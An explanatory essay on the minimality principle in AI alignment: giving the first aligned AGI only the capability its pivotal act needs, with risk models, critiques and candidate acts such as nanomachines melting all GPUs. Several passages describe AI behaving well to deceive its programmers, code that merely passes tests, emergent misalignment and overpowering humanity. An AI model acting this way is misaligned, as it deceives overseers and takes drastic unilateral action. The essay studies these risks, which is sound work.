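# The minimality principle: giving the first aligned AI only the cognition its pivotal act needs

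## Where the principle comes from and what it assumes

The minimality principle is the design rule that the first powerful artificial intelligence should have the capability it needs for one particular job and as little other capability as possible. Phone permissions follow the same rule. A torch app needs the lamp but not the contacts list, so refusing it the contacts limits the harm a badly written or malicious app can do. A reader replying to Andrew Critch's *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) made this comparison for AI, adding that any technique that weakens a system in some important way is a net gain if the system can still do its main job.

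The comparison understates the proposal. The rule covers what the system can think about as well as what it may access. The job is also extreme, because the system has to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. The idea comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. MIRI made it part of a longer argument about how humanity might survive the arrival of machines smarter than people.

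### The vocabulary

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can learn and solve problems in most domains at least as well as humans. Alignment is the problem of building such systems so that, in the words of Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, "running them is a good idea". Arbital was an online encyclopaedia, and Yudkowsky wrote many of its entries on AI.

In the strict sense defined by the wiki of the forum LessWrong, a pivotal act is an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. The definition is strict because people could otherwise argue that almost any research is relevant to humanity's survival through a long enough chain of influences (truck drivers lose their jobs, growth slows, countries become more hostile, an arms race gets harder to prevent). One of the wiki's examples of a pivotal act is an AI that copies fifty human researchers into computers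 and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed. They would still have to solve alignment, but would have centuries of working time to do it. Writers on the first AGI mostly use the term more narrowly, for a single large action, done with the first powerful AI, that prevents others from building an AI that destroys the world. Until about 2021, "pivotal" covered catastrophes as well as rescues.

It is trivial to make a perfectly safe AI that can do nothing pivotal, and LessWrong's example is Google Maps. The difficulty for the minimality principle is finding an act that is big enough to matter but that a limited system could perform.

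A task-directed AGI is one candidate for such a system. It carries out human orders of limited scope and has no open-ended goals of its own. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this type a "genie" and contrasts it with a "sovereign", an AI that acts on its own in pursuit of long-term goals in the world. Limits on scope are harder to specify than they look. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* illustrates this with the sorcerer's apprentice from the Disney film, who orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron and ends up with a flooded workshop. Suppose the broomstick's utility is 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by one o'clock and 0 otherwise. This goal concerns a single cauldron, has a deadline and has a maximum utility. But a broomstick that maximises expected utility will maximise the probability that the cauldron is full, and that probability never reaches exactly 1, because a camera might be faulty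 or a memory corrupt. Adding another bucket always raises it slightly. For every plan there is therefore a slightly better one that takes more work, so the broomstick keeps pouring.

The fix is to change the decision rule so that the AI accepts any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95, carries it out, and stops. This limits the effort the goal requires, but it does not yet rule out excessive plans such as flooding the workshop, which also meets the 0.95 threshold.

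Arbital gives several reasons why a task-directed AGI might be easier to make safe than a sovereign. The task-directed system can ask its users questions before and during the work, and its tasks end. Describing a safe way to cure cancer, though hard, may be easier than describing everything that humans value. Most relevant here, such a system does not need to be as powerful as possible, so its builders can in principle restrict its power to what the task requires, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself without limit. The drawback is that whoever gives the orders faces a lasting temptation.

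Commenters on the Arbital entry had already disagreed about how much safety this adds. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thought it added little and had a serious drawback. He argued that an AI that must ask a human for each objective is at a severe disadvantage against one that predicts the human's answer, and he expected errors in such predictions to be mostly harmless. Yudkowsky replied that predicting people well enough was itself a large part of the problem. He thought it more than 50% likely that a sovereign is a lot harder to build than a cautious genie, but gave some probability to the opposite case, in which nearly all the difficulty lies in getting an AI to do anything one specifies at all. In that case, an AI limited to narrow tasks would be almost as hard to build as a sovereign.

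The last term is the acute risk period. LessWrong's *Acute Risk Period* defines it broadly as the stretch of history in which it is possible to destroy all of civilisation, whether by nuclear war or by AI. In the argument for minimality, it means only the time when several actors could build a catastrophic AI and nothing yet prevents them. A pivotal act would end this period.

### The statement of October 2017

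The canonical text is *Minimality principle* (Yudkowsky, 2017), a very short Arbital entry last edited on 19 October of that year. Yudkowsky also calls the rule the "Principle of Least Everything". He starts from the claim that the builders of the first sufficiently advanced AI work in an extremely dangerous situation, where a marginally more powerful system is marginally more dangerous. He does not argue for this claim in the entry. He concludes from it that the first AGI should carry out the least dangerous plan for preventing the AGIs that come right after it from destroying the world "six months later".

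The rule differs from ordinary caution in how it measures danger. Yudkowsky ranks plans by how dangerous the AI's required thinking is, rather than by how risky the physical steps look. On this measure, a plan that used alarming hardware but required only narrow engineering could rank as safer than a campaign of gentle persuasion that required the AI to understand human minds in depth.

The principle also applies within the system. If a class of thought is dangerous but occasionally necessary, the AI should do as little of it as it can. Yudkowsky's example is searching every possible domain for strategies to achieve a goal. He suggests a design in which routine operations search within only one domain. A search across all domains would be rare and visible to the programmers, who would have to explicitly approve it beforehand and check the results before the AI went any further.

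He names three ideas that derive from the principle. The first is task-directed AGI. The second is "taskishness", the property of a system in which every internal process, not just the top-level goal, tries to do only a bounded amount. The third is mild optimisation, in which an AI told to paint a car pink paints one car pink without straining to perfect the result. Arbital's *Mild optimization* distinguishes this from low impact, since an AI might try as hard as possible to keep its side effects small, which would not be mild.

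"Inherit" describes a logical order, not a historical one. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, had defined the task-directed kind of system a year and a half earlier. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Limited AGI*, last updated in February, already cites the minimality principle as a motive for limiting an AI's powers, so the idea is older than October, which is the date of the entry's last edit. Arbital's *Minimality principle* uses "principle" to mean only a very general design goal that has informed a range of specific proposals, on a level with "understand what is going on inside the AI", and the principle has no threshold or unit of measurement.

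### MIRI's chain of reasoning

Six weeks later the idea reappeared inside a larger argument. MIRI (2017) included a statement of strategy in the fundraising appeal that it published on 1 December. The method was to begin with the outcome one wants, ask for the likeliest way in which it could come about, and repeat the question until the answer is something people can do today. The first six steps therefore run backwards in time:

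1. **A good long-run future.** Nobody can yet say with confidence what this would look like, and anyone who rushes to lock in one conception of it will probably make catastrophic mistakes. Humanity needs time first.
2. **A stable period.** In it people can acquire the knowledge and judgement to decide well, and can solve alignment for fully autonomous systems. The stability depends on an earlier end to the immediate danger.
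3. **An end to the acute risk period.** MIRI expected irreversible decisions under strong time pressure to turn out catastrophically badly, so removing the pressure takes priority. That calls for some practical means.
4. **A risk-mitigating technology.** MIRI wrote that a number of plausible future technologies could serve, and did not name them. Whichever it is has to arrive soon enough.
5. **Technological development by task-directed AGI.** MIRI expected AGI to come before any other technology that could end the danger. If early AGI is safe to use at all, it expected that a project could safely automate a fairly small set of concrete science and engineering tasks, and that these would suffice. The project then needs a system it can trust with them.
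6. **Minimal aligned AGI.** This is an aligned system with the bare minimum of capabilities for ending the acute risk period. MIRI's reason for the minimum was that it expected alignment to be very difficult and each addition to make it substantially more so.

Step 6 depends on further conditions. The project that builds the system needs a technological lead long enough to spend substantial time on safety, along with tight security, trustworthy leadership and a habit of not publishing its dangerous results. Its developers must be able to explain which problem each part of the system is solving. The field therefore has to choose approaches to AGI early on that allow this understanding, because MIRI did not expect most approaches to be alignable afterwards without delays of several years. In 2017, MIRI believed that no existing project met all the conditions for an adequate one.

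MIRI expected each step to hold but had not demonstrated any of them, and it presented the whole chain as its "mainline" scenario alongside less likely routes. Step 5 matters most for minimality. If a small set of concrete tasks is enough to end the danger, the least capable sufficient system may be far weaker than the strongest one a laboratory could build, and the rule then meaningfully limits what the laboratory should build. If ending the danger takes broad competence, even the least capable sufficient system must be broadly competent, and the rule excludes little. MIRI did not list the tasks. It promised more detail, but when a reader later asked for it, MIRI's Rob Bensinger answered that some of the topics were sensitive and that he did not expect any big strategy posts within six months.

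Bensinger corrected two misreadings in *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*. The numbered list described what MIRI would be least surprised to see in a world where things went well, but some people had taken it for MIRI's own plan to build an AGI. Others had read "minimal aligned AGI" as "minimally aligned AGI", and concluded that MIRI was telling developers to do as little safety work as possible and deploy at once, or to keep the system weak instead of making it reliable. MIRI meant that a project should keep the system minimal in addition to doing the most thorough alignment work it can. Bensinger wrote that a good plan should work or fail safely even if the system turns out much smarter than its makers intended.

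### Three assumptions, and who rejects them

The argument first assumes that several actors will come within reach of a dangerous AI in quick succession, within months or a few years. Otherwise, the first project would have no deadline. Critch, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), quotes Yudkowsky giving the intervals as six months for a rival company's laboratory and, if someone stops that company, a year for an open-source group. Christiano, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), accepts that catastrophically risky systems could exist soon but rejects the sharp jump in capability that this timeline assumes. He argues that by the time any AI could decisively overpower humanity, somewhat weaker systems will already have transformed research or done the damage themselves.

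The principle also assumes that one act can end the danger, because "minimal" here means the least cognition that act needs. Christiano calls the idea of a pivotal act misguided because aligned systems can lower the risk in many ways, such as speeding up alignment research and demonstrating the danger convincingly, and none of these has to be decisive. Critch agrees that unsafe projects left running would probably lead to extinction, but he denies that the first laboratory to succeed should shut the others down by force. It can instead show influential outsiders what its systems do and help them to regulate. Defenders of the pivotal act reply that institutions are unlikely to respond in time, so the disagreement is more about politics than about AI.

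Finally, the principle assumes that aligning a powerful system is hard, and that it gets harder as the system becomes more capable. If alignment were easy, a developer who held back capability would give up useful work for little gain in safety. Quintin Pope, in *My Objections to “We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), rejects Yudkowsky's case that current methods cannot produce an aligned AI, because he thinks human values form by a fairly simple process not very different from deep learning. Christiano takes a middle position, arguing that society has spent so little effort on the problem that nobody yet knows how hard it is.

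The principle also fails if alignment is so hard that no one can align even the minimal system. Yudkowsky has moved toward this view. By the time of the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, he and his colleague Nate Soares thought that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its present level of ability, and favoured worldwide coordination against building powerful AGI.

### Removing a capability and restricting access to it

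A developer can make a system less capable in two ways. In capability removal, the developer makes the system unable to do something, either by choosing what it learns from or by later changing its weights, the numbers a neural network learns in training. In access restriction, the developer leaves the ability in the system but denies it the permission, tools or data to use it. The reader who compared AI to phone apps mixed the two. App permissions restrict access, but his example for AI, scrubbing computer code from the training data of a language model such as GPT-3, is an attempt at removal.

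If someone lifts a restriction on an ability, or the system finds a way around it, the system can use the ability at full strength, whereas it would have to relearn an ability that developers had actually removed.

Yudkowsky's statement of the principle requires the operators' permission for searches across all domains, but elsewhere he prefers a deeper restriction. *Limited AGI* gives the rule as "don't run the search", as opposed to making sure that the search returns the right answer. Bensinger, replying to a reader's question, likewise put his hope in an AI that does not even try to look for solutions its makers do not want, and little in one that looks for them but fails because of roadblocks such as too little hardware. Even this does not strictly remove the capability, since a system may be able to run a search that it never starts. Removing a capability is difficult because, as Yudkowsky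 himself points out, a general intelligence has no separate modules for thinking about cars and planes, so its makers cannot simply build the two at different levels of ability.

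## Why each added capability is said to add risk

Yudkowsky did not defend the claim that extra power brings extra danger in his 2017 entry, and the defence is scattered over later texts. Part of it is in Bensinger's 2018 clarification, and part is in Yudkowsky's September 2021 debate with Richard Ngo, a more optimistic AI safety researcher, about how hard alignment will be. The rest is in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons to expect disaster, which Yudkowsky first posted in June 2022.

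### Four premises

Put in order, the argument runs as follows:

1. Developers must align each capability. They have to get the system to use every ability it has in the way they intend, and Bensinger wrote that each extra one makes this harder. Yudkowsky gives a reason why good behaviour will not simply spread from one ability to the next. He thinks that a fairly simple core structure explains why intelligence works across so many domains, and that alignment has no such core.
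2. Each capability is a further point of failure. The developers may make a mistake in aligning it, whereas an ability that the system lacks cannot go wrong.
3. Some capabilities open easy routes to harm. Yudkowsky told Ngo that a problem is dangerous when solving it requires a powerful mind to think about a domain in which harmful strategies then become easy to find.
4. Nobody can correct a fatal error afterwards. If the first system at a dangerous level of intelligence is misaligned, it kills everyone, and there is no second attempt.

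If all four hold, adding an ability that the pivotal act does not need raises the chance of irreversible disaster without helping to achieve the act.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about irreversible errors. Yudkowsky attributes nearly all the lethality of the alignment problem to such errors, and thinks that with unlimited retries people would find out within a hundred years which ideas work. In ordinary software, developers can repair a fault in an unneeded feature. AI developers can make their mistakes on weaker systems first, and would have many chances to do so if progress is more gradual, as Christiano expects. Yudkowsky expects this to help only partly, because some problems will not appear until a system is already strong. His example is an AI that behaves well in order to deceive its programmers. If that problem is typical in how early it appears, about half of the problems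 of very powerful systems will first appear even later.

### Why the ranking goes by thinking

Yudkowsky denies that operators can judge the risk of a plan from its visible steps when the AI is smarter than they are, though this is sensible for human work, where an inspector has some idea of what each step will lead to. He compares the operators to someone in the thirteenth century who sees the correct design of an air conditioner and still cannot tell why cold air would come out, because the design relies on physical laws that nobody has discovered yet. A harmless-looking step is therefore weak evidence of a harmless plan. Operators may, however, be able to control which subjects the AI has to think about.

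In his conversation with Yudkowsky, Ngo suggested a mild-looking pivotal act on which the two ways of ranking disagree. The AI would make progress on the alignment problem faster than humans can. Its output would be research, and Ngo thought that solving intellectual problems seemed less dangerous than achieving outcomes in the world. Yudkowsky ranked this as more dangerous than having an AI engineer nanosystems, which are molecular-scale machines, because the alignment researcher would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail, whereas the nanosystem designer would mostly have to understand physics and chemistry. He added that every AI output has effects in the world, whatever its makers call it. He described the nanosystem domain as lethally dangerous too, but less so.

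He put an AI that only proves theorems, and never has to explain them to anyone, at the far end of his ranking. He said that building such a system would immediately become the obvious line of research if it could perform a pivotal act, but he knew of no pivotal act that required so little capability.

In the same exchange, he said he expected the first deployable alignment solution, if one ever arrives, to consist 98% of not thinking about dangerous topics that the task does not need. The other 2% would be thinking about a dangerous topic without coming up with a strategy that kills everyone. The percentages are a figure of speech, and he gave no calculation for them.

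He limited the 98% to topics close to the ability to invent very dangerous outputs, so keeping a nanosystem designer ignorant of medieval poetry would presumably gain little. The 2% may be small, but it is hard because it is the alignment problem itself, confined to the one dangerous domain that the task requires.

### Counting the ways to fail

A toy model shows how much the number of capabilities could matter. Suppose that each capability is safe with probability 0.98, independently of the others. This figure is arbitrary and unrelated to Yudkowsky's 98%. The probability that all *n* capabilities are safe is then 0.98 to the power *n*, which is about 0.90 for five capabilities and about 0.36 for fifty.

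Capabilities can also be dangerous in combination. Several of the lethal systems Yudkowsky describes in *AGI Ruin* combine capabilities, such as an AI that can design a nanosystem, get onto the internet without permission, and pay a human to assemble the parts. With *n* capabilities there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so five capabilities make 10 pairs and fifty make 1,225. Suppose each pair is also independently safe, with the much higher probability of 0.999. The chance that nothing goes wrong then falls only slightly with five capabilities, to 0.89, but it falls to 0.11 with fifty.

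The model so far treats all capabilities as equally dangerous, which is unrealistic. Suppose again that there are fifty capabilities, ignoring the pairs, but that forty-nine are each safe with probability 0.999 and one is safe with probability 0.5. The whole system is then safe with probability 0.48. Removing the dangerous capability raises this to 0.95, while removing forty of the others raises it only to 0.50. A developer who can tell which capabilities are dangerous therefore gets nearly all the benefit by leaving those out. If the pivotal act needs the dangerous capability, removing the others reduces the risk very little.

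### When failures share a cause

All these figures depend on failures being independent, which may not be true of alignment. A system's goals could be a property of the whole system. In that case, each new ability might serve good goals without separate alignment work, but bad goals would make every ability unsafe at once.

To include this possibility, let *s* be the probability of a shared flaw that makes the system unsafe regardless of its capabilities, and let *e* be the probability that any given capability fails independently. A system with *n* capabilities is then safe with probability (1 − *s*)(1 − *e*)ⁿ. The table compares several assumptions.

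| Assumption | 5 capabilities | 50 capabilities | Gain from removing 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each fails independently, 2% of the time | 0.90 | 0.36 | 54 points |
| Each still fails about 2% of the time, but a shared flaw causes 1.8 points of this | 0.97 | 0.89 | 8 points |
| Each fails independently 2% of the time, and a shared flaw is also 90% likely | 0.09 | 0.04 | 5 points |

When a shared flaw causes most of the failures, removing capabilities does little to reduce risk, because large and small systems then face about the same risk, which depends mostly on how likely the flaw is. In a discussion with Ngo about a different question, Yudkowsky similarly said that removing five reasons for failure does not help much if two much harder ones remain.

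His own account of how alignment fails is closer to a shared flaw than to independent failures. In *AGI Ruin* he expects rapid gains in capability to break many safeguards at about the same time. His one historical example is human evolution. Natural selection had shaped people to leave descendants, but when they quickly gained technology and culture, many of the assumptions tying their behaviour to that result failed together, and they invented contraception. If AI safeguards fail together in the same way, it is wrong to calculate the risk by multiplying separate probabilities.

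The argument from numbers therefore works only if a large share of failures have separate causes. The argument from easy routes to harm requires a weaker assumption, because even if a single bad goal causes every failure, the damage depends on what the AI can do in pursuit of that goal. An AI that knows nothing of biology, for example, would struggle to design a virus. Removing a dangerous ability can thus help even when failures share a cause. It would be a complete solution only if the remaining system were passively safe, meaning too weak to do great damage whatever its goal, and MIRI denies that any system capable of a pivotal act could be passively safe.

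Experiments could show which case holds. Researchers could reward a model for misbehaving in one narrow task and check whether it misbehaves in unrelated ones. They could also repair a fault in one ability and see whether failures elsewhere become rarer. The most direct test would be to train two versions of a system, one on far fewer subjects than the other, and compare how often each fails at a job they share.

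Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) is about Claude Mythos Preview, a large language model that the company had released only to a limited set of customers. It distinguishes "direct misalignment", in which a model repeats in use the bad behaviour that its training rewarded, from "emergent misalignment", in which a narrow and possibly harmless fault generalises into different and possibly more dangerous behaviour. A model that learns in training to write code that merely passes the tests, and then does the same for customers, has the direct kind. Direct faults behave roughly like the independent failures in the toy model, while emergent ones behave more like the shared flaw.

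Anthropic considers both possible. Its researchers were able to train misaligned models deliberately, but small changes to the company's normal training did not readily produce coherent or subtle misalignment. This is mild evidence against a shared flaw that arises easily. However, the experiments used versions of Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic says it has limited confidence that the result carries over to Mythos Preview, because Mythos Preview is so much more capable. The systems that the minimality principle concerns would differ even more from the models tested.

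### Minimality and safety engineering

Bensinger's clarification, that minimality comes on top of heavy safety engineering and does not replace it, makes good sense in terms of the formula. Engineering lowers *s* and *e*, the chances of a shared flaw and of separate ones, while minimality lowers *n*. He wrote in *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* that keeping a system minimal "adds a lot of value if your fundamentals are really good". The table bears him out. Cutting fifty capabilities to five adds 54 points when there is no shared flaw, and about 5 points when a shared flaw is 90% likely. A project that neglects its engineering because its system is small throws away most of what smallness could have given it. (In relative terms the cut multiplies the chance of safety by about 2.5 in both cases, so even a project with poor prospects has some reason to make it.)

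A reader asked Bensinger whether a project could leave one problem unsolved if it expected the problem to appear only above a certain scale and ran the system well below that scale. He answered that a project that has to rely heavily on this with its first AGI is probably "in a really bad state".

His requirement that the system also fail safely if it proves stronger than intended matters because developers can only estimate what a system can do. A design that depends on the system being weak fails when that estimate is wrong. If capabilities come bundled, training aimed at five may produce twenty. If each independently has a 2% chance of failing, the system is safe with probability 0.67, rather than the 0.90 its developers believed. The true figure could easily be lower, because they would have tested and guarded only the five capabilities they knew about.

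### Could more capability make the same task safer?

The argument so far covers only the harm an ability can do, but abilities also prevent accidents. The enchanted broomstick that floods the workshop doesn't know that people mind floods, and a better-informed broomstick might foresee the damage and understand what the apprentice meant. On this view, an AI with only the knowledge its task requires could be more dangerous than one that knows much more.

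The most developed statement of this view is *Reframing Superintelligence*, in which the engineer K. Eric Drexler (2019) argues that developers can limit what an AI does without limiting what it knows. His main example is machine translation. A perfect translator would have to know about human motives, cultural references, sport and technical subjects, and developers have every reason to add more such knowledge. Yet the system would still only turn one piece of text into another, because its developers trained it to do nothing else.

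He then suggests that broad knowledge could improve safety. Machine learning could use news, history, fiction, law and philosophy to build models that predict what people approve of. Another AI system could check its plans against such a model and ask for human advice when the model predicts that people would be concerned. The most difficult case for minimality is an AI designed to avoid significant side effects. It has to know which effects people regard as significant, so this safety measure itself requires wide knowledge of human affairs. Ngo took a broadly similar position in the 2021 conversation. He found it plausible that an AI trained mainly to make predictions could understand the world much better than humans do while lacking much of the machinery that humans use to pursue goals.

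Drexler qualifies his proposal in several ways. He leaves open how many tasks resemble translation, and he warns that the same broad understanding could create enormous risks if it served autonomous corporations that maximise profit without constraint. A model of approval can evaluate the consequences that an AI predicts and intends, but it may miss those that nobody predicted. He also says that the standards for approval may be fairly simple for self-driving cars but intractable for tasks with broad effects on human affairs. A pivotal act has such effects, so his case is weakest where the minimality principle applies.

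Drexler's main example, machine translation, is also out of date. The translation systems of 2019 did little besides translate. Mythos Preview is a language model with very broad knowledge, and Anthropic uses it extensively as an autonomous agent to write software and do other technical work. A developer who wanted Drexler's combination of wide knowledge and a narrow job would now have to choose it deliberately.

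Yudkowsky's more specific objection to approval models is that people make systematic errors when they rate an AI's behaviour, so the model that best predicts their ratings will also predict their mistakes. An AI that searches hard for plans with high predicted approval will tend to find plans that people would wrongly approve. The objection is weaker against an AI that uses the model only to veto plans or to decide when to ask for help, which is closer to what Drexler has in mind. The separate dangers of giving an AI a detailed model of people would still apply in both cases.

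A model can be better aligned than its predecessors and still pose more risk. In April 2026, Anthropic described Mythos Preview as apparently the best-aligned model it had released, and in the same document rated the overall risk from the model as "very low, but higher than for previous models". In Anthropic's breakdown of the risk, a model causes harm only if it attempts something harmful and the attempt succeeds. Better alignment makes attempts rarer, while greater capability makes them more likely to succeed and more damaging when they do. If a new model made half as many harmful attempts but each was three times as likely to succeed, the expected number of successes would rise by half.

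Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, quoted in *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*, gives three ways in which the model's capability raised the risk. A more capable model can do more harm when it acts on a bad intention or a dangerous misunderstanding. It often accomplishes tasks by methods that users find less intuitive, which makes casual oversight harder. It is also more useful when left to work alone, which gives people an incentive to watch it less. Anthropic compared the model to a careful, experienced mountaineering guide, who can put clients in greater danger than a careless novice would by taking them to places the novice could not reach. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* quotes this analogy.

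Drexler's defenders can fairly object that the comparison is not between models doing the same task. Part of the extra risk arose because people gave Mythos Preview harder work and supervised it less closely. A project that kept the task and supervision fixed, as the minimality principle would require, could avoid that part, but the model's failures would still do more damage and its methods would still be harder to follow. Anthropic's evidence shows that a gain in alignment can be smaller than the increase in risk that comes with capability, but not that a less informed model would have done the same jobs more safely.

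It is also uncertain how large the gain in alignment was. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Claude Mythos* that a model this capable would have been able to look aligned whether or not it was. Good test results are therefore weaker evidence of alignment in a strong model than in a weak one, which makes it harder to confirm by testing that added capability has made a system safer.

Later models do not show a steady improvement either. In June 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Mythos Preview in behavioural tests. When it released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, so the new rating reflects lower confidence rather than a measured decline in alignment.

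If Drexler is right about even a few kinds of knowledge, two versions of the minimality principle lead to different designs. MIRI's strategy called for the bare minimum of capabilities, which would exclude any knowledge the pivotal act doesn't need. Yudkowsky's entry calls for the least dangerous plan, which allows extra knowledge wherever it prevents more harm than it makes possible. For example, an AI could design nanosystems without knowing which materials are poisonous to people, but few developers would think that ignorance made it safer.

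## How much capability a pivotal act needs

Whether an AI needs a piece of knowledge depends on its task. A developer who had to build the least capable AI possible, with no task for it, could paint "2 + 2 = 4" on a rock, which Arbital's *Pivotal act* gives as an example of an absolutely safe AI. The minimality principle constrains a developer only once someone has chosen an act. The act sets the capability floor, which is the least capability that can accomplish it, and a developer who follows the principle stays near that floor.

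Arbital therefore treats the choice of act as the central question for every limited-AI proposal. The answer is not obvious, because most things worth doing require general cognitive ability.

The act also has to be large. Arbital compares AI development to dealing from a deck in which the aces are superintelligences, red for good ones and black for bad. The other cards are ordinary AI products, which don't end the game. An act that raised the share of red aces from 10% to 90% would be pivotal. One that raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be highly desirable but not pivotal. Curing cancer or making a billion dollars on the stock market would not be pivotal either, and a world government with strong powers to monitor dangerous technologies is a borderline case.

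Let *H* be what people can do without advanced AI, *F* the least capability the chosen pivotal act needs, and *A* the capability of the most capable system that developers can align before their lead runs out. A plan built on the act works only if *H* < *F* ≤ *A*. People could do the act today if *F* were below *H*, and developers could not trust any system capable of it if *F* were above *A*. In a discussion with Ngo about the time available, Yudkowsky estimated that the period in which only a few actors have AGI would last three months to two years in the best case.

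Alignment research tries to raise *A*, while choosing a less demanding act lowers *F*. (A single scale is a simplification. An AI could surpass every chemist and know nothing of politics, so an act really has a separate floor for each kind of ability.)

### The candidate acts

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is melting all the world's GPUs, the processors on which developers train large AI systems. The AI would design tiny self-replicating machines, release them into the open air, and use them only to melt GPUs. He does not advocate this. He believes that every sufficiently powerful act is far outside what politics would tolerate, so he chose one he can truthfully say he has no plans to carry out. He calls the example a mild overestimate of the capability required. He thinks it would be needlessly difficult to align an AI for this task, because the AI would have to master molecular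 engineering and its machines would have to find GPUs all over a complicated world without damaging anything else. He has an easier act in mind but has not named it, so nobody else can check how much less capability would be enough.

The example may in one respect underestimate the capability needed. A commenter on LessWrong objected that melting the GPUs would not be pivotal unless something also prevented people from making new ones. Others pointed out that computation does not require GPUs, and that even a brilliant design takes time to turn into factories and supply chains. If these objections hold, the act would require permanent policing rather than a single strike, and the AI or its operators would have to recognise forbidden computing in forms nobody had foreseen.

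The capability needed depends just as much on how much delay counts as success. Someone who would settle for a few extra years needs a much less capable AI than someone who wants the danger to end. A LessWrong discussion, *launch a nuclear weapon at every semiconductor fab on earth*, applied Arbital's definition of a pivotal act to an act that needs no AI, and one participant judged that even this would be only borderline pivotal.

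Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem*, describes a test that Yudkowsky has used for years. An AI has to place two strawberries on a plate, identical at the cellular level but not necessarily the molecular level, and then do nothing else. Copying cells requires great capability. Getting strawberries rather than some other result shows that the makers can direct the system. Stopping afterwards suggests that it is corrigible, meaning that it accepts limits and correction from its operators. The task is not itself a pivotal act, but proponents of the test think that it poses an alignment problem similar in kind to that of a real pivotal act, and about as hard.

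The strawberry task is much more contained than melting GPUs. It is bounded in space and time, the materials can sit next to the machine, and nobody is trying to stop it. It could still demand more than a pivotal act does. One critic argued that even an aligned AI would probably fail, because about 1.8 people die every second and a system that cared about them would be reluctant to copy fruit and then do nothing. This is a problem for an AI with broad concern for humanity, but a task-directed AI, the kind the minimality principle favours, would not have that reason to keep acting after it had copied the fruit.

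Uploading human researchers, so that they can solve alignment themselves, requires similar engineering. In Arbital's version, the AI can build molecular machines but may not model human minds in any detail. Its operators ask for a device that scans brains and runs them with as little error as possible, and the AI must develop the device without simulating whole human brains as tests. One LessWrong reader suggested that such a system could learn on living tissue other than brains, and that people could then test the method on increasingly complex animals. The AI would need to know a lot about cells but almost nothing about what people want.

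However, the act itself could be dangerous. Arbital's list of possible catastrophes includes a brain scan so detailed that it reveals the cortex's algorithms and quickly leads to an unaligned AI. An AI could therefore give AI researchers the data they were missing even if it knew nothing about AI research.

A pivotal act that only required proving a theorem would need the least capability of all. Arbital describes a machine that can only produce computer-checkable proofs of theorems its operators chose beforehand. The operators throw each proof away after checking it, so they learn only that the theorem is provable. Nobody has found a way to save the world with that information. For the sake of argument, Yudkowsky imagined aliens who promise an aligned superintelligence in return for a proof of the ABC Conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. In that case, he said, developers might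 succeed with a shallow mind that had memorised a vast number of proof patterns through self-play and never understood mathematics as deeply as people do. He was not sure this would work, but it was possible under his model of intelligence.

### Alignment research as the act

Ngo proposed an AI that speeds up alignment research. Yudkowsky ranked this as more dangerous than nanosystem engineering because it involves AI code and human psychology. He added that a project able to do it safely would be better off choosing another act that requires less advanced alignment techniques.

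His later list in *AGI Ruin* helps explain the ranking. He considers a misaligned system lethal if it can build something smarter than itself on computers it has hacked, or if it can treat people as machinery to manipulate and has any two-way channel to them. An AI that does alignment research would have much of the knowledge needed for both, and its job would include talking to people. An AI that designs nanosystems would also work on a lethal subject, but it could in principle lack these two abilities.

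Checking the work is also harder. A computer can verify a formal proof, but no comparable procedure can verify that a new AI design is safe, so the AI would have to convince its human readers. Yudkowsky told Ngo that helping with alignment did not overlap significantly with supplying a checkable proof.

Ngo thought that people could fairly safely ask questions of a roughly human-level AI if nothing in its training resembled the struggle for power that shaped human evolution. Yudkowsky partly agreed. He thought an AI with the general ability of a dull person, trained only on subjects like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world, but he was more worried about one at Einstein's level. Original alignment research presumably requires ability closer to Einstein's, so this concession supports Ngo's view less than it seems to.

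The same dispute came up again in a discussion of AI 2040, a proposal to pause AI development at a high level of capability, use the existing AI to research alignment, and only then continue. *nicholas decker in hell* quotes an objection from the economics blogger Nicholas Decker. He argues that alignment research is just capabilities research, in which people fix particular faults as they do in aviation safety, and that they will find nothing deep without contact with the systems they study. If he is right, any AI that could do alignment research could also do AI research, which would support Yudkowsky's ranking.

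The table compares the candidates. Arbital's *Principles in AI alignment* says that some proposed pivotal acts do not seem to require an AI to understand people in great detail. The entries in the last column are inferences from what the tasks involve, and no experiment has confirmed them.

| Act or test | Knowledge needed | Knowledge that could be left out |
|---|---|---|
| Melting all GPUs | Molecular engineering; how to find chips and avoid other damage in the open world | Detailed psychology; AI design |
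| Copying a strawberry (a test only) | Molecular engineering; plant cells | Human minds; AI design; most of the outside world |
| Uploading researchers | Molecular engineering; brain tissue; accurate simulation | How people choose, approve or react; AI design |
| Proving a theorem (no known pivotal use) | Formal mathematics | Almost everything else |
| Faster alignment research | AI design and code; human psychology | Molecular engineering; most of biology |

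### The claim that no weak act exists

A weak pivotal act is one that a passively safe system could perform. A developer who found such an act could avoid most of the alignment problem, but Yudkowsky argues in points 5 to 7 of *AGI Ruin* (2022) that none exist.

In point 5, he argues that building a very weak system and stopping there achieves nothing, because other developers will later build stronger ones. Passive safety alone is not enough, since even a sponge is passively safe. He thinks proposals to use AI only for some harmless-sounding purpose nearly always fail, either because the purpose takes powerful thinking that is not passively safe or, more often, because achieving it would leave a rival laboratory free to destroy the world six months later.

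This leads to point 6, that the developers have to align a system on one very large task while few others have AGI. Yudkowsky tests proposals by asking how they would align a system able to shut down all the GPUs in the world. He finds that the proposed system is usually too weak for the job, or that a version strong enough would no longer be easy to align.

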